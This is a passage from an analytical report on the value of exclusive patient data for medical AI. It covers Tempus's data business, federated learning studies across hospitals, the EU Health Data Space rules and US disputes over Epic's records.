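Tempus's data customers come back. Tempus (2026) reports that it signed data agreements with more than 70 customers in 2025 and that its net revenue retention was about 126%. By the usual definition, this means that for every $100 customers paid in 2024, the same group paid about $126 in 2025, even counting those who left or spent less. One or two very large contracts can raise this figure, so it doesn't show that most customers spent more. Signed contracts were worth more than $1.1 billion at the end of the year. Bristol Myers Squibb, a customer in 2025, has since agreed to license cancer data through 2031, according to Tempus (2026). The data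 business also kept growing in the second quarter of 2026, when a licence to a joint venture with SoftBank ended.

Treatment records go out of date as new drugs arrive, so drug companies have a reason to keep buying data from Tempus. For the same reason, Tempus's archive would lose value if its laboratory stopped adding new records.

Profit has come more slowly. Tempus lost $80 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to AP's *Tempus* (2025). It reported net income of $5.6 million for the second quarter of 2026, but only because its shares in the test maker Personalis had risen in value by $98.5 million. Operating expenses exceeded gross profit by $75.9 million. Much of that gap was employee pay in shares, which uses no cash, and Tempus's operations used only $7.5 million of cash in the quarter.

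*AKTIONÄR-Tipp Tempus AI* (Doepke, 2026) reports that Tempus was also profitable in the third quarter of 2026. The company expects revenue of about $1.6 billion for the year.

### What buyers pay for a patient's record

Tempus doesn't publish a price list, but some of its contracts allow rough estimates of its prices. In October 2026 it agreed to supply neurology data to Pathos, which uses AI to develop drugs. EconoTimes' *Tempus Sets $55 Million Ceiling for Pathos Neurology Data Contract* (2026) gives a target of 500,000 records over five years and a maximum payment of $55 million, or $110 a record if Tempus reaches both.

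Pathos also joined AstraZeneca in a larger deal in 2025, which engaged Tempus to build a foundation model for cancer. The deal was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to MarketBeat's (2025) coverage of Tempus's November investor call. Tempus trained the model on 2.5 million records. If the deal is worth at least $200 million, the buyers are paying at least $80 per record, although that also covers building the model.

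| Measure | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Average payment for a cancer test | 1,720 |
| Average payment for a test for inherited disease | 760 |
| Neurology record for Pathos, at the contract's ceiling | 110 |
| Record used in the AstraZeneca and Pathos model, including development | At least 80 |
| Yearly data and applications revenue for each record Tempus holds | About 7 |

The last figure is revenue for the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four and divided by 50 million records. It is so low because most of those records probably earn little or nothing. Tempus can license one record to many customers, so it can earn more than $110 from a patient. Pathos has close ties to Tempus's leadership, so an unconnected buyer might have agreed to a different price.

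Even so, the estimates suggest that licensing a record once brings in much less than the test that produced it. A company that collected records only to license them would need very low costs per patient or many buyers for each record.

Investors have not paid a premium for Tempus's data. In his annual letter, Tempus's Lefkofsky writes that the company's shares traded at about 7 times expected 2026 revenue at the end of 2025, compared with 9 times for Guardant and 10 times for Natera, which both sell cancer tests. He blames a "knowledge gap" among investors, who in his view understand either laboratories or data companies but not both. He argues that the data business alone would be worth more than $10 billion at 15 times forward revenue, the middle of the range he gives for AI and data companies.

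That valuation requires about $670 million in yearly revenue. The data business's revenue grew 31% in 2025, to about $316 million. Another year at that rate would bring it to about $414 million, worth $6.2 billion at his multiple. His figure is justified only if investors pay today for revenue that Tempus would need several more years to reach.

Tempus shares rose 11% after the company reported its third-quarter 2026 results (BFM Bourse's *Tempus AI bondit de 11%*). Three weeks later, Earnings Feed's *TEM* (2026) listed them at $57.04, slightly below their price at the end of 2025, even though revenue had grown by more than a fifth.

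### The model for AstraZeneca

Tempus delivered the first version of the cancer model in the second quarter of 2026, about three months later than it had expected. The 2.5 million records used to train it contain more than 250 million pages of clinical notes, 450,000 medical images and 500,000 genetic sequences.

A count of patients doesn't show how many records a model used or what data they contained. The model used about 5% of the records Tempus holds. At most a fifth of the patients in the training data had a genetic sequence, and at most 18% had an image. Patients with notes, images and sequences must be fewer still, and a rival would find their records hardest to replace.

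As a first test, Tempus used the model to separate patients with one type of lung cancer by how well they responded to standard treatment. The model also predicted which patients had responded in several clinical trials, some of them blinded. Tempus gives no accuracy figures for either test and no comparison with a model trained on fewer patients. The main public evidence of the model's value is therefore AstraZeneca's agreement to pay, made before the model existed.

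### The purchase of Paige

In 2025 Tempus bought Paige, which had access to millions of digital pathology slides. Paige had also built the Virchow models, whose results are close to those of rivals trained on far fewer slides. Despite these assets, Paige was not yet profitable. Tempus said in its third-quarter results for 2025 that it expected Paige to add about $5 million to its losses each quarter, or about $20 million a year at that rate.

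The slides may be worth more to Tempus than they were to Paige, because Tempus can match them to the results of its genetic tests. In October 2026, Tempus (2026) presented a study of more than 60,000 cases of advanced lung cancer. Its software analysed routine slides for signs of 12 biomarkers that normally require a laboratory test. For each biomarker, it identified more than 80% of the patients who had it. That figure does not account for false alarms, and a program that flagged every patient would find 100%. But to train such software, a rival would need both slides and tumour sequencing results from thousands of patients.

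In 2026 Tempus set up an open-source consortium with Memorial Sloan Kettering, Yale and other institutions, which suggests that it isn't relying on secrecy in pathology.

### Laboratory, data or models

Tempus's own AI products bring in the least revenue. Lefkofsky concedes that its three main applications, including its purely algorithmic diagnostic tests, bring in "relatively small amounts of revenue today." Its newer tools for doctors and researchers also build on other companies' general-purpose models, and competitors can use the same models. Payment may improve, since the US agency that runs Medicare has proposed a new payment category for clinical AI services.

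The laboratory brings in most of the money, and Tempus continues to invest in it. On 1 December 2026 it completed its purchase of Personalis for about $600 million in cash and $900 million in shares (secwatch.observer, *Tempus closes $1.5B Personalis acquisition*, 2026). Personalis makes a blood test that looks for traces of cancer after treatment. Reuter (2026), in *Tempus to acquire cancer test maker Personalis for $1.5B*, describes the deal as one of several signs of industry interest in blood-based cancer tests. Lefkofsky expects the test to strengthen the flywheel because doctors repeat it, and each patient's results show how the disease changes over time. He also had a simpler reason to buy, which was that Tempus already sold the test for Personalis and test volume had grown by 38% in one quarter.

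The effect of data is hard to see in test sales. Tempus ran 31% more cancer tests in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Lefkofsky credits its technology, but also notes that medical guidelines now recommend such testing for more patients, which helps every laboratory. Growth in the volume of Tempus's tests for inherited disease fell from 37% to 2% in three quarters. These tests come from Ambry, which Tempus now owns and which was one of the first companies to compete with Myriad in 2013. Tempus says it had been winning customers from competitors and that those gains have slowed. If its growing data had kept widening its lead, it should have kept winning them.

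If a competitor received a full copy of Tempus's records, most doctors would probably keep ordering the same tests, because Tempus would still have its laboratories, sales staff, insurance coverage and connections to about 7,000 healthcare providers. Drug companies, however, could buy the data from either company, so its price would probably fall. This suggests that exclusive data mainly protects the quarter of Tempus's business that sells data. Tempus's position depends first on its laboratory and then on the scarcity of the linked records the laboratory produces. Tempus has not yet shown that its models are better than its rivals'.

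### Competitors with similar records

Such data is scarce only to a degree, because other companies collect it too. Caris Life Sciences, based in Texas, also profiles tumours, keeps the results and links them to patients' treatment and survival. It is growing too, and in November 2026 it raised its revenue forecast for the year (Caris Life Sciences, 2026).

Flatiron Health sells record software to cancer clinics and prepares de-identified data from those records for researchers. The drug company Roche owns both Flatiron and Foundation Medicine, a tumour-testing laboratory, and the two companies have linked their data on patients they share. A drug company can therefore buy clinical and genetic data on the same patients from a seller other than Tempus.

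How much this competition lowers prices depends on what a customer wants to study. Any of these collections may contain enough patients with a common mutation, so the customer can choose the cheapest. But if a mutation is found in only one lung cancer in a thousand, each seller may have just a few dozen suitable patients, and the customer may need to license data from every seller.

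## Training across hospitals without pooling records

Hospitals produced most of the records that companies such as Epic and Tempus hold, and still have their own copies. Smaller hospitals might therefore match a company with a huge collection by training a model together. Federated learning lets them do this without pooling their records. Or one hospital can train a model alone and let the others adapt it.

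### How federated learning works

A central server sends every hospital a copy of the same model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients and returns the changed parameters, but no patient records. The server averages the parameters and sends out the result as the new shared model. Each cycle is called a round.

In the most common version, hospitals with more patients count for more. *FedMann*, a feasibility study on the blood cancer multiple myeloma, uses this kind of average. For two hospitals, A and B, the formula is

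w = (n_A·w_A + n_B·w_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Here w is one parameter of the new shared model, w_A and w_B are its values after training at each hospital, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of training patients. Suppose the parameter is the weight that a sepsis model gives to a fast pulse, and it starts at 0.50. Training raises it to 0.60 at hospital A, which has 3,000 patients, and to 1.00 at hospital B, which has 1,000. The new value is (3,000 × 0.60 + 1,000 × 1.00) ÷ 4,000 = 0.70, and both hospitals start the next round from 0.70. The server does the same for every parameter in the model, often millions of them. Because A counts three times as much as B, the shared model may work poorly for B if B's patients are unusual.

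Hospitals don't need to exchange parameters often. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive care records from three US health systems in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*. When the server averaged the parameters only once, at the end of training, the mean AUC was 0.767. It was 0.779 with five rounds of averaging and 0.781 with 10 or 50.

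### The 71-site brain tumour study

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known large federation, which trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Surgeons and radiotherapists need these outlines to plan treatment. Only about three people in 100,000 get the disease, so few hospitals see many cases.

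The study covered 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Sixteen sites had supplied the 231 public cases used to train the starting model, 49 joined the federated training, and the team held out six for testing. The team scored the overlap between the model's outlines and experts' outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). At the participating sites, the starting model scored 0.62 on the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove. Federated training improved this by 33%, to about 0.82. At the six held-out sites, the improvement was 27%.

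Most of the benefit came from the first few thousand patients. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, was far better than the starting model. The final model was trained on more than twice as many cases but was not significantly better than the intermediate one. By then the model differed from the experts by no more than they differed from one another, which left little room for improvement.

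Pati and colleagues also had the four largest sites train separate models, then combined the models' predictions. The federated model did not do significantly better than this combination. The test had only 154 patients, so it could have missed a small difference, and all four sites had started from the public model, which was already trained on data from 16 sites. Even so, a few large cancer centres can apparently do nearly as well as a worldwide federation on this task. If so, a company would gain little from exclusive access to all 71 sites.

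### Federations in 2025 and 2026

Burkhart and colleagues' study is more useful for judging whether federated training can replace a large pool of records, because the three systems also let the team pool their records. The table gives the average AUC for 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. All the models had the same design and the same amount of training per patient. The federated results are for a version of averaging that carries over part of the previous round's change.

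| Health system | Patients | Its own model | Better of the two other systems' models | Federated model | Model trained on pooled records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 22,000 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern Medicine | 65,756 | 0.794 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 34,495 | 0.798 | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.808 |

In Burkhart and colleagues' study, pooling records raised AUC by only 0.008 to 0.020 over what each system achieved alone, and federated training lost essentially all of that gain. Their conclusion that federation preserves most of the performance of pooling is true of the total scores, but not of the improvement from pooling. The differences are also about as large as the uncertainty in each score. The federated model was most useful to hospitals with little data. A hospital's own model generally became competitive once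 trained on about 3,000 patients.

In two other federations, the hospitals with the least data or the weakest models also gained most. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) studied 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals and found substantial gains mainly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centres improved, with the largest gains at those with the weakest models, and the average AUC rose from 0.845 to 0.872. Its method tailored the shared model to each centre, which may explain why almost all of them benefited. By contrast, *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* tested delirium prediction across eleven Austrian hospitals and found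 an improvement that was not statistically significant.

Adding sites doesn't reliably produce a better model. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.603 for a federated model with ten sites and 0.597 with 50, while pooling the records of all 50 gave 0.613. These scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the study mainly shows that the software works. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* compares the two approaches across five intensive care databases. AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 with federated training and from 0.67 to 0.83 with pooling. The share of patients who came off the ventilator successfully varied from 18% to 46% between databases, probably in part because hospitals document care differently.

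The Cancer AI Alliance's first dataset covers more than a million patients from four US cancer centres, according to The ASCO Post's *AI as Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*. Tempus's model for AstraZeneca draws on 2.5 million records. The alliance has $40 million in funding and seven technology partners, according to MSK, one of the four centres. It began with eight research projects, including work on rare cancers and on predicting how patients respond to treatment, according to Dana-Farber, another member. Grassberger, a researcher, told Fred Hutch (2026), also a member, that he was encouraged but cautious because he had seen many approaches fail over 15 years.

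Governments are paying for federations too. NCI's *Federated Learning* (2026) describes four US cancer centres jointly adapting Google's MedGemma to match patients with clinical trials. The centres exchange a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Canada is backing 14 projects with 55 partners (ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI*, 2026).

### Five drug companies and OpenFold3

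Drug research provides stronger evidence that training across private collections can help. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the structure of a protein with a drug molecule attached. They used 20,167 structures from their drug programmes and kept them on their own computers.

Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of drug molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8% on 1,056 structures kept out of training. The joint model beat every public model tested and every version trained on one company's data alone. Apheris supplied the federated technology, so it has an interest in the result. The test structures came from the same five companies, so the improvement might be smaller for a company whose drugs look different.

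The private data probably helped so much because public data of this kind is scarce. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* notes that the main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 include an approved or experimental drug. The companies roughly tripled that number. Federation may help hospitals as much with rare diseases, which have few cases in public collections, but probably not with reading ordinary ECGs.

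### Moving a Stanford model to Toronto and Boston

A hospital can also benefit from another hospital's patients without joining a federation, if the other hospital shares a trained model. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) took a publicly available model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and tested it at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. At both hospitals, they tested the model as released and again after further pretraining on local records. The table gives the average AUC for eight predictions, such as death in hospital and dangerously low blood sugar.

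| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained on all local labelled patients | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model as released | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

In both cities, only the model with further pretraining was significantly better than the conventional one.

Starting from the Stanford model greatly reduced the local data needed. With 10% of Toronto's records or 40% of Boston's, the adapted model did not perform significantly differently from a foundation model the team trained from scratch on all of that hospital's records. It also needed only 128 labelled patients per task to match the conventional model, which used every labelled patient available. A start-up working with one hospital could therefore build a competitive model without millions of records of its own.

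The size and variety of the original collection may still matter. Stanford's model worked better in Toronto than Boston's did, and better in Boston than Toronto's did. Stanford had the most patients, but it also treated both adults and children, while Toronto's patients were children and Boston's were adults, so Guo and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of variety. Either way, an institution with a large, varied collection can produce a better starting model, which it can sell or withhold. Stanford released its model, which gave other hospitals much of the benefit.

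Burkhart and colleagues' more recent results support the main finding. With longer training, their models had an average AUC of 0.810 on patients from the health system where each was trained and 0.785 on patients from the other two. A conventional method's AUC fell about three times as much when it was moved to another system. But a large hospital still did better with a model trained on its own data. Northwestern had about three times as many patients as the University of Chicago, yet its model had an AUC of 0.776 at Chicago, compared with 0.801 for Chicago's own model. This agrees with the earlier test of New York's RAVEN model at Stanford, where models trained on local labels did better.

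### When another hospital's images make a model worse

Adding a second hospital's patients can also lead a model to learn the wrong patterns. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise conditions such as pneumonia, using four public collections of chest X-rays separately and in pairs. They measured each model's accuracy on sick and healthy patients at each of two hospitals, then compared models by the lowest of these four scores.

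Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. When the team kept the total number of training images the same, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons. A hospital that checks only average accuracy could miss this harm.

The likely cause is that X-rays, like pathology slides, contain signs of where they were made. In one US collection, 26% of images showed fluid in the lungs, compared with 1.2% in a Spanish one. If a developer combines the two, about 98% of the images with fluid come from the US hospital. A model can then do well on average by learning to recognise images from the US hospital and rating fluid as more likely in them. It will tend to miss fluid in Spanish patients and raise false alarms about healthy Americans.

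Compton and colleagues found evidence of this shortcut, guessing the diagnosis from the hospital, in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. Accuracy rose in the groups where that guess was right and fell in the others. Extra data almost always helped to detect an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often made pneumonia detection worse. Balancing the collections so that each had the same share of sick patients fixed the problem only sometimes.

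More recent studies also find that differences between hospitals can outweigh the benefit of more data. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), accuracy and stability tended to fall as more institutions joined, especially with three or four very different ones. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports uneven benefits across six clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean, and recommends fine-tuning the shared model at clinics with unusual patients. A company with a large pooled collection faces the same difficulty, so the number of hospitals in its collection is a poor measure of how well its model will work at a new one.

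### Coding, privacy, governance and ownership

Hospitals have to code their patient data in the same way before they can train a model together. Burkhart and colleagues had experts translate each system's laboratory and monitoring codes into a common intensive care format, and they warn that automatic translation can be much worse. Guo and colleagues also converted both hospitals' records to a common format, but the Stanford model's vocabulary lacked many local codes. The model processed 51% fewer coded events in Toronto, and 31% fewer in Boston, than the models built there. Epic probably avoids much of this work because every hospital in Cosmos uses its software.

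Some privacy risks remain even when each hospital keeps its own records. Updates to the model's parameters depend on the patients it learned from, so someone who obtains them may be able to recover information about those patients. A dishonest member could also send false updates to spoil the model or make it memorise more about other members' patients. Encryption methods can hide the updates but require more computing. Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect the result, usually by adding random noise, but it can make the model less accurate. Pati and colleagues considered secure connections and protected hardware sufficient because the sites in their federation trusted one another.

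Running a federation also takes a lot of staff time. At the sites in the brain tumour study, security officers questioned the organisers, and technical staff tested the network connection before training could begin. The organisers then explained the rules for drawing tumour outlines and answered many emails and calls. One site with 46 patients had drawn some outlines wrongly, and the team found the problem only after training because the scans had stayed at the hospital. A company with pooled records can check them all itself. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists complexity, privacy risks and uneven accuracy among the method's drawbacks.

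Members must also agree who owns the joint model. Pati and colleagues released theirs to the public, so hospitals outside the federation could use it too, while the OpenFold3 partners' contracts give the weights only to the companies that took part. A small biotech company that did not contribute has no right to them. The contract therefore determines whether federated learning opens the market to others or gives the members a shared exclusive advantage.

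### Mayo Clinic Platform

Mayo Clinic Platform could develop in either direction. Other health systems join it through a network called Platform_Connect. Einstein Hospital Israelita in Brazil agreed to join in July 2026, according to *Mayo Clinic and Einstein Hospital Israelita Partner to Expand Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect* (Pennic, 2026). The members are separate institutions, as in a federation, but Mayo runs the platform.

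The platform gives researchers a large head start. Gelareh Zadeh, a neurosurgeon and the platform's chief medical officer, had previously spent five years assembling data on a few thousand brain tumour patients. Mayo Clinic reports that the platform gave her team immediate access to data on nearly 4,000 people with glioblastoma and 5,000 with another type of brain tumour, along with 15,000 MRI scans. Pati and colleagues needed 71 sites to reach 6,314 glioblastoma patients, although their data also included expert tumour outlines, which take specialists' time to produce.

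Mayo's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, presents the platform as a resource for researchers and outside developers, and argues that countries should invest in making health data easier to use. He aims for broader access than Epic allows for Cosmos, which is open only to contributors. But if Mayo and its partners restricted access to members or selected companies, other researchers and developers would be shut out.

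Being excluded would matter most for rare diseases and for research that needs tissue as well as records. In a related project, Mayo has brought more than 6.6 million biological samples from over 219,000 patients into one digital system and is linking them to medical records. A rival group of hospitals could not match this resource through federated learning unless they had stored samples from their own patients.

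## Laws that open patient data to rivals

Epic and Mayo Clinic decide who may use the patient data on their platforms, but a law could take away some of that control. The European Union has passed a law that will require most holders of health data to supply it to approved applicants, including companies that want to train AI. US law helps a doctor fetch one patient's record but leaves nearly all access to training data to private contracts.

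### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's Regulation 2025/327, signed in February 2025, creates the European Health Data Space. Part of it covers patient care, for example by letting a doctor in Spain read a German visitor's records. The part that matters for AI covers secondary use, the use of health data for research, policy or other purposes beyond the patient's own treatment.

The duty to supply data falls on "health data holders". *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a leaflet from SPMS, a Portuguese health ministry body, explains that these can be public or private and include organisations that process personal health data while providing care or working in the health sector. A hospital qualifies, and a company that keeps patient data from its diagnostic software may too. Individuals and microenterprises (firms with fewer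 than ten staff and low turnover) are exempt unless their country decides otherwise.

Holders must supply health records, insurance claims, genetic data, disease registries, clinical trial data, biobank data and data from medical devices. Device data might include the scores that an AI product generates in use, in which case the law would cover some of the data that a flywheel depends on. The law does not cover trained models, so a rival could obtain the records used to train a model but not its parameters.

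The permitted purposes include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices and AI systems. The work must count as health research that aims to benefit patients, health professionals or other users. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising, hiring decisions or insurance premiums.

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model on hospital records from three countries. It sends one application to a health data access body, a public authority that every member state must designate, and the system forwards the application to the other two countries. The start-up has to explain its purpose, justify the data it wants and show that it has the right expertise. The access body has three months to decide. If it grants a permit, the hospitals have up to three months to hand over the data, and the access body normally has another two to make it available.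 The whole process can therefore take eight months, or 14 if the access body extends the first two deadlines.

The start-up works with the records inside a secure computing environment and never receives its own copy. It gets anonymised data unless it can show that it needs pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. A model that follows patients for years would probably need pseudonymised data, because it has to link each person's records. The permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once for up to ten more.

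Taking the finished model out could be difficult, because users may download only non-personal data and a model's parameters can retain information about the patients whose data it was trained on. The articles on secondary use don't specify when a trained model counts as non-personal, so the access bodies will have to decide. Users must also publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and the articles don't specify whether a model counts as a result. If access bodies decided that it does, a company would have little reason to train a commercial product this way.

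### Trade secrets and opt-outs

A holder can't refuse a request just by calling its data a trade secret. It has to tell the access body which parts need protection and why. The access body then chooses the safeguards, which may include a contract between the holder and the user. If no safeguard can adequately address a serious risk to the holder's trade secrets, the access body must refuse access. A company that has spent years paying specialists to label its scans will presumably argue that its data falls under this exception. How much exclusivity the law removes will depend largely on how often access bodies accept that argument.

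Holders that fail to supply data face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a holder repeatedly refuses to cooperate, an access body can also bar it for up to five years from applying for other organisations' data, while still requiring it to supply its own.

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. An opt-out applies only to permits that an access body approves afterwards, so a company with an earlier permit may keep using the data. Countries may make exceptions only for public bodies and others doing public health work, so an ordinary AI company applying for a new permit cannot use the records of anyone who has opted out.

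Random opt-outs would do little harm to a large model. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, losing 5% of patients raises the reducible error by about 0.5%, and losing 20% raises it by 2.3%. The damage is greater if the patients who opt out differ from those who stay, for instance if patients with a stigmatised disease opt out more often. It is also greater for a rare disease with only a few dozen known cases.

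### When the European duties begin

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to tell the European Commission which access bodies they have chosen |
| 26 March 2029 | Holders must supply most kinds of data, including health records, claims, device data and biobank data |
| 26 March 2031 | The duty extends to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and behavioural factors |
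| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the system if they offer equivalent access |

Companies that hold tumour sequences therefore have two more years than those that hold ordinary records. Their protection may last longer in some countries, because member states can apply stricter measures to genetic, molecular and biobank data, according to BioMed Alliance (2026), a group of European medical research societies. National preparation is uneven. *Data and Digital*, a briefing from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, reports that Ireland has passed a first law to implement the system and plans others.

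A wider reform of EU data law could change the conditions for AI training before 2029. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was still a proposal in late October 2026. Marchandon, reporting for Reuters, wrote that it would let companies train AI on sensitive data, including health data, without explicit consent, and quoted critics who said it favoured large technology firms. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that member states' governments adopted a position on 21 October that keeps the existing definition of personal data. Companies therefore can't assume that replacing names with codes will free them from privacy law.

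Even after 2029, the EU regulation will have little effect on Cosmos, the largest collection of health records. In August 2025, none of the health systems contributing to Cosmos was in the EU. A European rival could train on European patients' records, but it couldn't use the regulation to demand Epic's American records.

### Fetching one record and training on millions

The main US rule on access comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which prohibits information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A practice is exempt if a law requires it or if it fits one of the rule's exceptions, such as protecting privacy. A record vendor that breaks the rule can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals can lose some Medicare payments.

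The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which went live in December 2023, provides a national network for exchanging patient records. When a patient from Ohio arrives unconscious at a hospital in Texas, the doctor's software sends the patient's name, date of birth and other details to a network in TEFCA. That network passes the request to others, and hospitals with a matching patient send back the record. Each request must state a purpose. The 2024 version of the agreement lists treatment, payment, healthcare operations, public health, government benefits and patients' access to their own data, but not training a commercial model.

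Under HIPAA, a company that wants a million patient records for training generally has to get each patient's authorisation, obtain a waiver from a research review board, or use de-identified data. The information-blocking rule covers identifiable records, so a hospital that declines to prepare a de-identified dataset for a start-up isn't breaking it. The rule also doesn't require Epic to open its Cosmos dataset, which is already de-identified.

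US rules help rivals indirectly. Since the end of 2023, certification requirements have made record vendors provide a way for hospitals to export all their patients' data. A hospital can use the export to move to another vendor, or to license its records to a second AI company after removing the names. But the hospital has to agree, and the AI company has to negotiate separately with every hospital whose data it wants. The EU system replaces most of those negotiations with a single application.

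### The disputes over Epic's records

Several opponents say Epic uses its control of records to shut out competitors. Their cases mostly concern identifiable records that other software needs to work, rather than training data.

Particle Health filed the first major case in September 2024, in New York (Particle Health, 2024). Particle retrieves medical records for its customers through exchange networks, and competes with Epic in "payer platforms", software that insurers use to review records in bulk. According to MedCity News' *Judge Advances Particle Health's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Epic* (2025), Particle accuses Epic of using its influence over Carequality, an exchange network older than TEFCA, to cut off access and protect Epic's own product. Epic calls the case baseless and says that Particle obtained confidential records under false pretences, which Particle denies.

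In September 2025 the judge allowed Particle's three monopolisation claims and its claim of interference with contracts to proceed (Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025)), but dismissed other claims. Each side called the ruling a success. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*, Epic points out that the judge found Carequality's corrective plan for Particle "entirely reasonable". At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would break the law if true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Epic did anything wrong.

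Texas sued Epic Systems in December 2025. Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge* (2025) summarises the state's theory as "Control the Data, Control the Market". Texas says that Epic's restrictions and fees keep health systems from using competitors' products, and that Epic's default settings limit parents' access to their children's records. It wants court orders to stop the conduct, structural remedies, civil penalties and damages. The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights* suggests, from the wording of the state's press release, that parental access may have been the stronger motive. Epic replies that its products work with outside systems and that hospitals, not Epic, control access to records. Gamble's *Epic Questions Validity of Texas Antitrust Suit, Defends Data Sharing Practices* (2026) reports that Epic also argues its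 contracts aren't covered by the Texas law on deceptive trade practices.

Epic faces two other lawsuits. CureIS Healthcare, which makes software for managed-care insurance, accuses Epic of monopolisation and of interfering with CureIS's customers. In 2026 a disability rights group brought a class action in Texas that combines antitrust and disability claims, and in May Epic asked the court to dismiss it. The Sequoia Project, the non-profit that coordinates TEFCA, lists these two cases and the two earlier ones as pending: *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corporation*, *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation*, *CureIS Healthcare, Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation* and *American Association for Disability Justice (AADJ) v. Epic Systems Corporation*.

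The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Epic. It has asked other health technology companies how Epic grants or withholds access to data, according to *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026). An investigation isn't a formal accusation, and Epic says it doesn't engage in anticompetitive behaviour. The FTC has declined to comment.

Epic has also filed a lawsuit of its own, alleging that SelfRx, a company that helps manage chronic conditions, had retrieved more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Epic dropped its claims against SelfRx in June 2026, after SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records (Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). Epic trained Comet on about a thousand times as many patients. A developer could not lawfully collect as much data as Comet was trained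 on through exchanges meant for care, and collecting even a small fraction of it would probably attract notice.

If hospitals control access, as Epic says, a rival can license their records, and Epic's hold on the data is weak. If Texas is right that fees and restrictions stop hospitals from sharing, Epic's protection comes from its contracts and software, and a court could remove that protection without affecting Cosmos. In either case, a rival would still lack the pooled and linked records that Epic has already prepared.

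### Foresight and public consent in England

England has more complete national health records than almost any other country, and researchers have already tried to train a model on them. In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training Foresight on de-identified records of 57 million people. Like Epic's Curiosity, Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's history. The records stayed inside a secure environment run by NHS England, which manages the health service.

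Family doctors objected to this use of the data, which NHS England had collected from their practices for research on COVID-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners questioned whether that purpose could cover training a general predictive model, and said that nobody had told it about the project. The researchers said they had approval for work related to COVID-19. NHS England paused the project within weeks.

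Foresight was an academic rather than commercial project, and it had many of the safeguards the European system relies on, including de-identified data and a secure environment. Those safeguards limit the risk that someone's records will leak, but they don't prevent a doctor from sharing records for one purpose and then learning from the news that they were used for another.

Patients can react quickly to plans to share their data. In 2021 England's health service proposed collecting family doctors' records for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and the government postponed the plan indefinitely. In a warning about the EU's Digital Omnibus, CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, argues that patients will make less of their data available if they lose trust in how others handle it. BioMed Alliance, by contrast, says that some institutions refuse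 to share data even when privacy law allows it, because they misread the law and fear the consequences.

The UK's next attempt is the Health Data Research Service, which the government announced in April 2025 with up to £500 million of public money and up to £100 million from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. Researchers will apply to one service instead of many data owners. The original plan was for the service to start by the end of 2026. Its terms for companies will affect competition. Under government guidance from 2019, NHS organisations should not grant anyone exclusive rights to raw patient data. If the new service follows that guidance, no company could keep the national records from its rivals, though the first to train a good model on them could still get ahead for a time.

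### Who gains from wider access

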